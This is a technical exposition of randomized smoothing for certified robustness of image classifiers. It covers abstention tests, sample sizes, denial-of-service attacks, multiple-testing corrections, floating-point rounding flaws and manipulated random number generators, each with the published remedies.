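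To bound the error for a given winner, Hung and Fithian compare it with each rival in turn. They hold fixed the total number of votes for the pair and the number for each other class. If the winner and the rival are equally likely, each of the pair's votes is a fair coin toss, so no unknown probabilities remain. Because the winner was selected for coming first, the calculation excludes every split of the pair's votes in which it would not have done so. The p-value for that rival is the probability, among the remaining splits, that the winner gets at least as many votes as it was observed to get.

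The winner is the most likely class only if it is more likely than every rival, so the p-value against each rival must be at most α. No multiple-comparison correction is needed, because those corrections are for procedures that make a claim when any one of many tests succeeds, and here every test must succeed. If some rival is at least as likely as the winner, the p-value against that rival is at most α with probability at most α. The largest p-value is at least as big, so the probability that it is at most α is also no more than α.

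Hung and Fithian then show that the runner-up always has the largest p-value, so a winner that passes against the runner-up passes against every other class. The runner-up is closest to the winner, but the result also depends on a property of the distribution called Schur-concavity. For votes, this means that more even counts can arise in more orders. For example, four votes can split two each between two classes in six orders, but three to one in only four.

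Without this property, comparing the winner only with the runner-up can fail badly. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) gives an example with five normally distributed measurements. Most have similar means and very little spread, while one has a slightly higher mean and a very large spread. When that measurement happens to come out low, one of the others wins, and its p-value against the runner-up can be as small as 2 × 10⁻⁹ even though its mean is not the highest. At α = 0.05, the test declares a false winner at least 34.4 percent of the time. The paper's corrected test compares the winner with every other measurement and gives a p-value of 0.42 for the same data. Vote counts have the property, so PREDICT can safely ignore every class below the top two.

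In the last step, the p-value for the runner-up is the ordinary two-sided one. If the two classes are equally likely, their split is symmetric, so conditioning on the winner having come first leaves half of the probability. Dividing the one-sided probability by one half doubles it.

### The price of picking the winner from the same votes

Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, explains the doubling more simply. When there is a tie, a one-sided p-value for a class fixed in advance is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Testing only the class that came out ahead gives only p-values below 1/2, and doubling them spreads them evenly between 0 and 1 again.

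CERTIFY chooses its class from separate selection votes, so it can use a one-sided test and avoid the doubling. Hung and Fithian point out that an independent sample would allow a one-sided test in their setting too. With 100 estimation votes, CERTIFY needs 66 for its chosen class. PREDICT needs 67 on a two-way split, one more than CERTIFY, but it doesn't need a selection sample.

Older methods required a larger lead when the votes were widely scattered. Hung and Fithian compare their test with a 1967 method of Gupta and Nagel, which requires a fixed lead, set for the worst case in which two classes share all the votes. Suppose that in a poll of 50 people, one candidate has 30 percent support and nine others share the rest equally. At α = 0.05, the new test identifies the leader about 30 percent of the time, and the old method about 10 percent. Corrections for comparing all pairs at once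 also require a larger lead as classes are added. Sood (2025), in *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure*, shows that for independent normal data the lead required by Tukey's test, a standard method of this kind, grows at least as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups, while the lead required against the runner-up does not grow.

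### "Exactly α" and "at most α"

Cohen and colleagues prove PREDICT's guarantee by multiplying the probability that a wrong class gets the most votes by the probability that PREDICT then fails to abstain. They cite Hung and Fithian and write that the second probability is exactly α, but it should be "at most α". Hung and Fithian get an exact level by randomizing the decision at the threshold, much as the randomized confidence bound does, and PREDICT does not randomize. With α = 0.001, if two classes are equally likely and share 100 votes, PREDICT returns one of them with probability 0.00087. With 20 votes the probability is 0.0004, and with ten or fewer it is zero. The guarantee still holds because PREDICT abstains at least as often as the proof requires.

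The true error rate is even lower when one class is slightly ahead. Near a two-way tie, the wrong class gets the most votes only about half the time, so with 100 votes PREDICT returns it with a probability of about 0.0004. If the top class is far ahead, a wrong class almost never gets the most votes, so the risk is negligible.

Hung and Fithian suggest using this slack to raise α by a factor of k/(k − 1), where k is the number of classes. For two classes this would double α, giving a one-sided test. Sood (2024) shows that the suggestion is wrong if two classes are exactly tied, because neither is strictly the best and any declaration is false. Sood also shows that, for two normal samples, a one-sided test is valid if the claim is only that the winner is at least as good as the other. This weaker claim would be enough for a two-class smoothed classifier, since Cohen and colleagues leave g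 undefined at an exact tie. The gain would be a single vote in 100, and with 1,000 classes the suggested increase in α is only 0.1 percent.

Sood found another flaw in the original proof. When three or more classes can tie for first place, the p-value for a single rival, conditional on which class won, can be slightly too small. PREDICT remains valid because the flaw arises when a third class is level with the top two, and PREDICT then returns a class only if that class also beats the third by the full margin, which makes a false answer much less likely.

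### Abstentions on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. They could not compute g exactly, so they took the class predicted most often across 100,000 noisy copies of each image as g's output.

| n | Correct label | Wrong label | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

PREDICT returned a class other than g's 0 percent of the time, rounded to the nearest percent. For n = 10,000, it abstained 1 percent of the time. The paper's main text and the table in its appendix both give this figure, and the table's row adds up to 100 only with it. The appendix's text gives 4 percent, which is a mistake.

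Most of the images on which PREDICT abstained at n = 100 were ones that g gets wrong. Increasing n to 10,000 resolved 11 percent of all images, 4 percent correctly and 7 percent incorrectly. g therefore misclassifies nearly two thirds of these close cases, compared with about 30 percent of images overall. Abstaining on them slightly raises the share of answers that are correct, which was 74 percent at n = 100 and 70 percent at n = 10,000. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sample as small as 100 loses little accuracy in practice. That is reasonable if someone can handle the abstentions, but an application that needs an answer for every image would have no label for one in eight.

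The abstention rate falls by a factor of three or four each time n grows tenfold. The required lead, as a share of the votes, shrinks by √10, or about 3.2, and the abstention rate would fall by about the same factor if the images with small gaps between the top two classes were spread fairly evenly over those gaps. By the same reasoning, the classifier would abstain on about 0.4 percent of images with 100,000 samples.

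The next table gives the chance that PREDICT abstains at α = 0.001 when only two classes receive votes. This chance depends sharply on the gap.

| p_A | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 90% |
| 0.55 | 99% | 56% | practically 0 |
| 0.60 | 91% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 0.70 | 22% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.84 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

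With 100 votes, PREDICT abstains more often than not when p_A is below about 0.67, which corresponds to a certified radius of at most 0.44σ. The abstentions therefore fall on inputs that are not very robust anyway.

At the same noise level, CERTIFY with 100,000 samples labelled 67 percent of images correctly, slightly fewer than PREDICT with 1,000 samples. Part of the difference presumably comes from images whose top class leads clearly but gets less than half the votes.

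### Choosing α and n

For a fixed number of samples n, a smaller α makes the test return the wrong class less often and abstain more often. With 100 votes split between two classes, the leading class needs 61 votes to be returned at α = 0.05, 64 at 0.01 and 67 at 0.001. A larger n reduces abstentions without raising the permitted error, but it takes more computation.

Lowering α takes only moderately more samples. The factor of 10.8 in the formula for n is the square of the normal quantile at α = 0.001, and it would be 6.6 at α = 0.01. Making the permitted error ten times smaller thus takes about 1.6 times as many samples for the same chance of a prediction. When two classes share all the votes, halving the gap between them takes four times as many samples, so for close inputs the gap affects the number of samples much more than α does.

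### What the test leaves open

PREDICT limits the chance of returning a class other than g's, not the chance of returning a wrong label. Cohen and colleagues call a prediction accurate if it matches g and correct if it matches the true label. A prediction can be accurate but incorrect, as 30 percent were at n = 10,000. It can also be correct but inaccurate, if g is wrong and the vote returns the true label by chance. Changing α or n cannot fix g's mistakes, because more votes only make PREDICT agree with g more reliably.

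PREDICT also returns no certified radius with its prediction. Even when g is robust at x, an attacker may be able to move the input to a point where PREDICT usually abstains.

Instead of abstaining, a procedure could return a short list of classes. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (Painsky, 2025) develops such lists for finding which machine learning algorithm is most likely to do best on a new dataset, and the same mathematics applies to votes. For large samples, the list contains every class whose vote share is within 2z√(s(1 − s)/n) of the leader's share s, where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. It includes the most likely class with probability at least 1 − α. If three classes get 55, 35 and 10 of 100 votes, PREDICT abstains, while the formula rules out only the third.

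A list with only one class amounts to a prediction, but Painsky's formula cannot fully replace the test. In the example with 30 votes for the leader and 8 for the runner-up, the margin is just over 0.30, so the list would include every class, even those with no votes, whereas PREDICT returns the leader. A user could therefore run PREDICT first and compute the list only if it abstains, giving each step a failure probability of α/2.

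Some experiments need a label for every input. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses certified robustness to protect privacy, reports abstentions when it measures certified radii, because an input that fails certification has no radius. When it tests attacks that exploit a model's answers, the model always returns a label. Otherwise an attack might fail only because the model abstained, and the defence would look better than it is.

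However, always returning the leading class gives up the guarantee. If two classes have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a run of 100 votes returns the wrong class about 42 percent of the time.

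## Abstention at perturbed inputs

A certificate describes the exact classifier g, but a deployed system estimates g's output by sampling fresh noise for each input. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius R cannot change g's class, but Cohen and colleagues point out that the attacker may be able to make PREDICT abstain. A perturbation slightly shorter than R can leave just over half the probability on the top class and just under half on a rival, which makes PREDICT abstain at a high rate.

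Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) object in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* that the certificate covers a theoretical classifier that "does not exist in practice", while the sampled classifier gives random answers near the boundary between two classes.

### The vote share at a perturbed input

A perturbation of length r lowers Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share by at most r/σ. At an input with certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the top class therefore keeps a vote share of at least

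Φ((R − r)/σ).

The lower bound on the top class's probability falls to one half at r = R. A linear base classifier attains this bound when the perturbation points straight towards the decision boundary. A neural network may lose votes more slowly, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

The number of samples needed follows from the voting test. If one rival takes all the other votes, PREDICT at α = 0.001 requires the winner to have about n/2 + 1.645√n votes. A class with share p gets np votes on average, with standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). To pass the test 99 percent of the time, the average must lie 2.33 standard deviations above the required count, which gives

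n = ((1.645 + 2.33√(p(1 − p))) / (p − 1/2))².

The table applies this to an input with R = 1 at σ = 0.5. The middle columns give the chance that PREDICT abstains.

| r | Lowest vote share | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Samples for a 99% chance of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | about 60 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 28% | practically 0 | practically 0 | about 200 |
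| 0.9 | 0.58 | 96% | 4% | practically 0 | about 1,250 |
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 96% | about 124,000 |

Near the boundary the formula simplifies to about 50σ²/(R − r)², so halving the remaining distance quadruples the number of samples needed. An attacker who can place the input precisely enough can therefore cause abstention at any fixed n, but when n is large this works only in a thin layer just inside the radius. If the remaining votes are spread over several other classes, PREDICT needs fewer samples than the table gives.

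### A radius that also ensures an answer

Cohen and colleagues suggest a remedy without working it out: certify a smaller radius, within which the top class leads by some margin. The size of the reduction follows from the vote share above. For a given n, let p* be the lowest share at which PREDICT returns the top class 99 percent of the time. The share stays at or above p* as long as

r ≤ R − σΦ⁻¹(p*).

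The amount to subtract depends on n, α and σ, but not on the input.

| n used by PREDICT | p* | Subtract from R | Radius left if R = 1 and σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.767 | 0.73σ | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.589 | 0.22σ | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.528 | 0.07σ | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 0.509 | 0.02σ | 0.99 |

In practice R comes from CERTIFY, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − α over the certification noise. When it holds, PREDICT returns the certified class in at least 99 percent of runs on each perturbed input within the smaller radius. This assumes that the attacker chooses the perturbation without knowing the noise PREDICT will draw, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* states explicitly.

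The reduction matters most for predictions that use few samples, which make smoothing practical. In Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5, 43 percent of images are correctly classified and certified at a radius of 0.5. To ensure an answer from 100 votes after a perturbation of size 0.5, an image needs a certified radius of about 0.87, which between 22 and 32 percent of images reach. With 10,000 votes the required radius is only 0.54, and few of the images certified at 0.5 fall short of it.

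### Certifying the input that arrives

The smaller radius is a guarantee about a known clean input. A deployed system receives only the incoming input, which an attacker may already have moved across the decision boundary, and a clear vote in PREDICT does not rule this out. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, the standard use is therefore to certify the incoming input itself. If g is constant within distance r of that input, and the attacker can move inputs by at most r, the clean original has the same class and the system can safely answer. Otherwise it abstains, which is a safe outcome under the paper's threat model.

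This makes denial of service easier. A perturbation of length r can reduce the certified radius from R to R − r, and the system still needs a radius of r at the new point. A certificate is therefore guaranteed only if R is at least 2r, even with unlimited samples. In the CIFAR-10 results above, 43 percent of images have a radius of at least 0.5, but only 22 percent have one of at least 1. An attacker limited to perturbations of length 0.5 could therefore remove the certificates from nearly half of the images certified when clean, although g's class would not change on any of them.

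The stricter check also makes it harder to get a wrong answer accepted. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) observes that an adversarial input with a certified radius of zero would probably trigger further inspection in a deployed system, so it studies attacks that look for a misclassified point with its own certificate. If the system requires a radius of r, such a point must lie at least R + r from the clean input, beyond the region where the system abstains.

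### Sample size and accuracy under attack

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how PREDICT's sample size, n, affects accuracy under attack in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Their attack uses the network's weights. It averages the network's scores over 128 noisy copies of the image and moves the image in small steps that reduce the correct class's average score, keeping it within a fixed distance of the original. They counted an image as correct only if PREDICT returned the right label without abstaining. Accuracy rose with n, which they attributed to fewer abstentions.

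The attack was designed to cause wrong labels, but inside the certified radius it cannot make g wrong. Lowering the correct class's share there can do little except cause abstentions, which reduce availability. Measured accuracy can therefore fall below certified accuracy without contradicting any certificate.

A later measurement seems to conflict with this. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that accuracy under a similar gradient attack levelled off at around five noisy copies. The final accuracy was the same whether the noise was fresh or fixed in advance, so the paper attributes it to averaging over nearby points rather than to randomness.

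The results probably differ because the experiments handled close votes differently. Even five unanimous votes have a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, so PREDICT would abstain on every image at any customary α. The later experiment must therefore have returned the leading class regardless of its margin. In the example above, at r = 0.9 with 100 votes, PREDICT abstains 96 percent of the time, while a plain majority vote returns g's class about 94 percent of the time. Most of the benefit Salman and colleagues found from larger samples therefore comes from passing the test, not from correcting the majority vote.

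Maho and colleagues found the opposite trend with attackers who see only the returned class. They ran three such attacks on 200 ImageNet images, with up to 2,000 queries each, against a majority vote that never abstained. All three attacks needed larger perturbations when the classifier used fewer samples. Each attack uses binary search to find the boundary, and random answers near the boundary cause errors in that search. This result is a weak argument for using few samples, because an attacker who has the network's weights does not need the search.

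Maho and colleagues also had to redefine a successful attack, since no perturbation fools a random classifier every time. They call a point an adversarial example of level 0.8 if the vote returns a class other than g's original one at least 80 percent of the time. With 100 votes and two classes, the wrong class needs a true probability of only about 54 percent per vote, which it can reach 0.1σ beyond the boundary. To save computation, however, their experiments required 80 percent of the individual votes to be wrong, which is a much stricter condition. They report that the choice of level made little difference to the results, presumably because the noise, 0.05 to 0.25, was small compared with the perturbations.

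### What to do with an abstention

Counting abstentions differently can change reported accuracy even without an attacker. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet test with 100 votes, accuracy is 65 percent if abstentions count as errors and 74 percent if they are excluded. If the system always returned the leading class instead of abstaining, accuracy would be about 69 percent, assuming that class is right as often as it was in the close cases that larger samples settled.

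An attack widens the differences in accuracy between these ways of handling abstentions. Suppose g is right on every image, each image has R = 1 at σ = 0.5, and the attacker lowers the correct class's vote share to the minimum possible at r = 0.9. With 100 votes, accuracy is 4 percent if abstentions count as errors, nearly 100 percent if they are left out, and 94 percent if the system always answers.

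Cohen et al. and Salman et al. count abstentions as errors, which is the right choice for a service that must answer every request. Attacks aimed only at denying service then lower the reported accuracy. However, this method doesn't distinguish refusals from wrong labels, which may be much more harmful. Leaving abstentions out is worse, since an attacker could block nearly every request without reducing the reported accuracy. Reporting the shares of correct, wrong and abstained inputs separately avoids both problems.

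In deployment, the system can pass the input to a person or a slower check. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, analyse this choice with two formulas. If the system abstains on a fraction a of inputs, its average usefulness and cost are

u_total = (1 − a)u_model + a·u_fallback,

c_total = c_model + a·c_fallback.

When a classifier abstains, the system can fall back on a simpler model, hand-written rules or a constant output, which always gives an answer but a less useful one. It can instead refuse a login, stop a vehicle, run a more precise certifier or ask a person, which preserves the quality of the answers but makes the system less available. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as an automated prediction.

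The attacker controls the abstention rate. Suppose PREDICT uses 100 forward passes and a slower check, run only when PREDICT abstains, uses another 10,000. At the 12 percent abstention rate on clean ImageNet images, the average is 1,300 passes per image. If an attacker forces every input to the slower check, the average rises to 10,100, nearly eight times as much. A fallback sized for normal traffic could not keep up, so it needs enough capacity to check every input. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that sends uncertain malware scans to human reviewers. An attacker who triggers enough of these reviews can delay everyone's updates. Their own attacks tamper with the training of other kinds of certified classifier, but perturbing an input can be enough to make a smoothed classifier abstain.

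A slower check also needs a fallback. In the earlier example, 10,000 votes settle nearly every input at r = 0.9 but leave 96 percent unresolved at r = 0.99. Better training can make the fallback necessary less often. Salman and colleagues report that CERTIFY abstained on 29.5 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images with the best earlier model at a radius of 1, but on 5.8 percent with their best model at that radius, which they trained on adversarial examples.

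If a classifier always returns a label, a denial-of-service attacker has no refusals to exploit and no fallback to overload. *Robust Privacy* uses this policy when it tests attacks, but reports abstentions when it measures certified radii, because omitting them would overstate the guarantee. In its test on medical insurance records at σ = 1, the abstention rate was 8.12 percent with 1,000 samples and 3.63 percent with 5,000.

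In one attack test, the attacker tries to reconstruct a typical face for a chosen identity by changing a synthetic image and watching the returned label. Abstentions alone could have blocked this attack, since some runs used only ten noisy copies, and at the paper's certification α of 0.01, ten votes pass the abstention test only if they are unanimous. But the classifier returned a label for every query, and smoothing with σ = 0.1 and 100 copies still reduced the attack's success rate from 73 to 4 percent, so abstentions cannot explain the reduction.

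Always answering is a sound way to test such a defence, but in a deployed system it lets an attacker keep trying. At r = 0.9 in the example, a majority of 100 votes is wrong about once in 18 runs, so an attacker who can resubmit the same image will soon get a wrong label. At the same r, PREDICT would return the wrong class less than once in a million runs.

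## Error rates over test sets, repeated runs and imperfect random numbers

The failure probability α applies to one run of CERTIFY on one input, so the expected number of failures grows with the number of runs. At α = 0.001, a test set of 10,000 images can produce up to ten false certificates on average, with no way to tell which ones are false.

For this reason Cohen and colleagues call their published figures "approximate" certified accuracy. The true certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images for which g returns the correct label everywhere within r. The approximate figure is the share for which CERTIFY returns the correct label and a radius of at least r. With 100,000 samples, false certificates raise the approximate figure by at most 0.1 percentage points on average, while sampling error can lower it by about a point by excluding images that g does classify robustly.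 The published figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### A lower bound on the true accuracy

Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 6 converts the approximate figure into a guaranteed one. Suppose CERTIFY returns the correct label and a radius of at least r on Y of m test images. Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ over the noise draws,

true certified accuracy ≥ (Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)) / (1 − α).

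An image on which g is not both correct and robust at r enters the count Y with probability at most α. The first term subtracted is an upper bound on the expected share of test images wrongly counted. The next two terms come from Bernstein's inequality and allow for a run with more wrongly counted images than expected. The table shows the calculation for an observed accuracy of 49 percent, with α and ρ both 0.001.

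| | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false certificates | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |
| Allowance for bad luck | 0.99 points | 0.14 points |
| Lower bound on true accuracy | 48.0% | 48.8% |

The subtracted terms total about 1.1 percentage points for 500 images and a quarter of a point for 10,000. Dividing by 1 − α then raises the result by about 0.05 points. Cohen and colleagues applied the correction to 500 ImageNet images at σ = 0.25, and the corrected and uncorrected accuracy curves almost overlapped.

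Their bound holds at one radius at a time, but counting the errors directly gives a bound that holds at all radii together. In 10,000 independent runs, the probability that the lower confidence bound L is too high more than 21 times is below 0.001, so subtracting 21 images, or 0.21 percentage points, from the whole accuracy curve is safe.

For small test sets, the choice of images matters more than either correction. If the 500 images are a random sample of a larger population, an observed rate of 49 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. Theorem 6 concerns only the images tested, so it does not cover this error.

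### Making every certificate hold at once

Theorem 6 allows for a few false certificates. A user who needs all m certificates to be true can apply the Bonferroni correction by running CERTIFY with α/m on each input. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* notes that this correction is valid even when the failures are dependent.

The binomial bound changes only slowly with α, so dividing α by m = 10,000 requires far less than a 10,000-fold increase in votes. For unanimous votes, the gap between the observed vote share and the bound is ln(1/α)/n, so keeping the same gap takes ln(m/α)/ln(1/α) times as many votes. For more mixed votes, the gap is proportional to z/√n, so the number of votes has to grow in proportion to z². The table starts from α = 0.001.

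| Certificates that must all hold | α for each | Radius from 100,000 unanimous votes | Extra votes to keep the radius, unanimous | Extra votes to keep the radius, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 3.81σ | none | none |
| 500 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.65σ | 1.9 times as many | 2.2 times as many |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 3.60σ | 2.3 times as many | 2.8 times as many |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 3.53σ | 3.0 times as many | 3.8 times as many |

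A user who keeps n at 100,000 loses little radius. In the earlier example with 99,000 votes for "dog", certifying 10,000 images together would reduce the radius from 2.29σ to 2.27σ.

Image segmentation, which labels every pixel, needs joint guarantees of this kind. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, call the plain α/N correction for N pixels "prohibitively expensive" because n must grow to avoid abstentions. The table suggests the increase is more modest, since even a million pixels require only three to four times as many votes. That still adds substantial computation when each forward pass processes a large image. The other difficulty they raise is more serious, because a single unstable pixel can ruin a certificate that must cover the whole image.

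They solve this by fixing a threshold τ in advance and testing whether each pixel's top class has a probability above τ. The procedure abstains on pixels that fail and gives all the others the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.67σ for τ = 0.75.

For such tests, *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) recommends the Holm correction, which is never worse than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest p-value with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. The gain is small unless nearly every test succeeds. If half of 10,000 tests succeed, the last threshold is only twice as high as Bonferroni's, so a test with unanimous votes needs about 4 percent fewer votes.

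### Spending α twice on one input

A user can also unknowingly raise the error rate on a single input, most simply by rerunning CERTIFY until it succeeds. At an exact two-way tie, each run at the usual settings has about a 0.1 percent chance of issuing a false certificate for the class it chose. The chance of at least one false certificate rises to about 1 percent over ten runs and about 63 percent over 1,000. Keeping the largest radius from several successful runs also raises the error rate.

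The correction is to fix the number of runs k in advance and give each run a failure probability of α/k. If k is unknown, the user can give the first run α/2, the second α/4, the third α/8, and so on, since the sum never exceeds α. The tenth run then has a failure probability of about one in a million, and 100,000 unanimous votes at that level still certify a radius of 3.64σ.

Adding samples after an abstention is a subtler version of the same mistake. If a user tests 1,000 votes at α = 0.001, abstains, extends the sample to 10,000 and tests all of them at the same α, only a tenth of the votes in the second test come from the first, so the combined error rate is still close to 0.002. With no limit on the number of extensions, a false certificate at a tie eventually becomes certain. Two planned tests at α/2 each are valid, as are procedures designed for repeated looks at the data.

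Checking early votes does not raise the error rate if those votes cannot produce a certificate. A user may draw 1,000 votes to judge whether an input is worth another 100,000, then compute L from the new votes alone at the full α. This is valid for the same reason as using a fresh sample for selection.

If a user runs CERTIFY at four values of σ and keeps the largest radius, the chance of an overestimate is up to 4α. Using α/4 for each run limits the chance to α but reduces the radius for 100,000 unanimous votes from 3.81σ to 3.77σ. Choosing σ from the selection votes avoids this reduction.

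Neither correction addresses the other problem, that each σ defines a different smoothed classifier. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) points out that the theorem requires the same noise distribution at the original and the perturbed input. If the user picks σ = 1 at x but would pick σ = 0.25 at a nearby point, a certificate for the σ = 1 classifier does not cover what the system would return at that point, no matter how many samples are drawn.

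One solution is to certify the choice of σ as well. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to choose σ. CERTIFY is run on both models, giving one radius within which σ stays the same and another within which the class stays the same. The smaller radius is valid for the whole system. Each run uses α/2, which lowers the radius for 100,000 unanimous votes by only about 0.02σ. The second model adds roughly 60 percent to the computation at inference.

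Choosing one σ for an entire dataset avoids this difficulty because g is then the same everywhere. If the user compares k noise levels on the same test set and reports the best accuracy, they can account for the choice by applying Theorem 6 to each level with ρ/k in place of ρ.

### Rounding errors

All of these corrections assume that the noise is exactly Gaussian and is added to the image without error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so they round both the noise and the sum. Voráček and Hein (2023) show in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that this rounding can make a certificate false, however many samples it uses.

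Their counterexample has a single input coordinate, and its base classifier returns 1 when the computer finds that

(x − a) + a = x, with a = 210/255,

and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the equation always holds. In floating-point arithmetic, it holds for practically every number produced by adding noise to a, but for only about 46 percent of those produced by adding noise to 0. Rounding leaves a pattern in the last digits of the sum, and this pattern partly reveals the starting point.

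With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the votes at a are unanimous. Hoeffding's bound gives a radius of 1.26, and Clopper–Pearson gives 1.9. But the smoothed classifier returns 0 at the point 0, which is 0.82 away and within both radii. The estimate of the vote share at a is correct, so reducing α would not help. The theorem fails because it requires the noise distributions around nearby inputs to overlap, and a base classifier that uses the last digits can distinguish them.

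The effect is stronger for images, which have many coordinates to check. Voráček and Hein built a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10 that gets certificates of radius 3 on all 1,000 test images they used, although each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. They warn that a company could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network to fake robustness on a test set it knows in advance.

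Their repair makes the rounding part of the classifier:

1. Round every noisy pixel to a fixed grid before f sees it. The theorem applies to f with this step included.
2. Calculate the exact probability of each grid value under Gaussian noise, using arithmetic of whatever precision is necessary.
3. Draw the rounded noise directly from these probabilities with uniform 64-bit random integers, so that the program never generates or adds an unrounded Gaussian number.

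The repaired procedure correctly certifies a radius of only 0.6 in the counterexample. On ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the repair changed certified accuracy by at most one percentage point, up or down, at any radius tested. These experiments give no sign that rounding inflates the usual published results, though they do not prove that it never does. The repair matters most when the person who built the classifier has a reason to cheat.

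The running time depends on whether the user draws fresh noise for each image.

| Dataset and samples | Standard method | Repair, noise reused across images | Repair, fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Reusing the noise leaves each image's guarantee intact, but the failures are no longer independent. Voráček and Hein remark that the literature does not require independence, but Theorem 6 does, because its proof applies Bernstein's inequality to independent runs. With shared noise, the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 images is still at most ten, but the failures could all occur together. The α/m correction remains valid.

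Reused noise must also stay secret from anyone who chooses the inputs or trains f, because the guarantee is derived for inputs and an f that are fixed before the noise is drawn. Someone who knows the noise could search for an image on which it happens to overstate the vote share.

Rounding can also break certificates that involve no sampling. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked random linear classifiers, measuring perturbations with ordinary floating-point code. For more than half of the classifiers, they found adversarial examples just inside the computed radius. They recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks an upper and a lower limit through every operation. Subtracting a small constant from the radius is not a general fix, because the error depends on the model and the data.

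Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the same paper's attack on randomized smoothing. They suspect that the attack tried many candidate perturbations and counted a simple majority for the wrong class as success. Some of its successes may therefore have been luck, just as a defender's may be when the defender makes the rerunning mistake.

### Weak and manipulated random numbers

Software usually generates noise with a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic formula that expands a short seed into a long sequence. Strictly speaking, the probability statements do not apply to such a sequence. Voráček and Hein suggest using a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage. If this generator produced false certificates noticeably more often than true randomness would, counting them would be such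 a test.

Reusing a random seed across machines can inflate the certified radius. If ten machines each draw 10,000 noisy copies from the same seed, the program counts 100,000 votes but has only 10,000 independent ones. If the votes were unanimous, the program would report a radius of 3.81σ when they support only 3.20σ. Giving each machine its own random stream prevents this.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, studied sabotage by altering a standard random number generator so that its supposedly Gaussian noise had the wrong shape. They then certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 samples each at σ = 0.25. Under the most effective change, the certified radius grew by more than half on 28 percent of the images for which the altered and original procedures agreed on the class. Under the mildest version of that change, the figure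 was 9 percent.

The largest increase was 81-fold, but the original radius on that image was at most 0.01, since no radius can exceed 0.80 at these settings. The moderate increases are more worrying because they turn ordinary certificates into plausible but false ones.

Standard tests of the generator's raw bits from NIST, the US standards institute, did not reliably detect the two least detectable changes until the input exceeded about 100,000 bits, although the recommended minimum for the relevant tests is 100 bits. A normality test on the finished noise worked better, detecting seven of the eight changes tried at the 0.01 significance level with 5,000 values.

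The attacker must control the victim's random numbers, so the attack is a remote concern for a researcher using a trusted library but more realistic when an outside company supplies the computing platform. Dahiya and colleagues cite the Dual EC generator, which became part of an official standard despite suspicions that the US National Security Agency had put a backdoor in it.

A user who doubts a random number generator can certify each input twice, using independently developed generators, and report the smaller radius if both runs return the same class. α needs no correction, because the reported radius is too large only if both runs overstate it. The certificate is therefore valid as long as either generator is sound.

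## What sampling costs and what a smaller fixed budget loses

Forward passes take almost all the computing time in randomized smoothing, while drawing noise, counting votes and computing a confidence bound take very little. Predicting a class takes about 50 to a few thousand passes per input. Certifying a radius takes 100,100 passes at Cohen and colleagues' settings and 2,000 to 10,000 in several recent papers.

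*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* counts the passes for each step separately. For a 50-layer network on ImageNet, it uses 50 passes to choose the class and 1,950 to bound its probability. Separate counts matter when a method reduces the passes for only one step. The paper's substitute for sampling cuts the second step to one pass, but the first still takes 50, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51.

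The same paper stores the network's outputs on the noisy copies, so trying another target radius takes only simple arithmetic. A new noise level or an updated network requires new passes. Seferis and colleagues point out that certifying m inputs with n copies each takes mn passes, which a developer must repeat after every update.

Pass counts are comparable only when the passes use the same network. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, by Sun and colleagues, uses a second smoothed model that doubles the number of passes but adds only 60 percent to the running time, presumably because its classifier is smaller.

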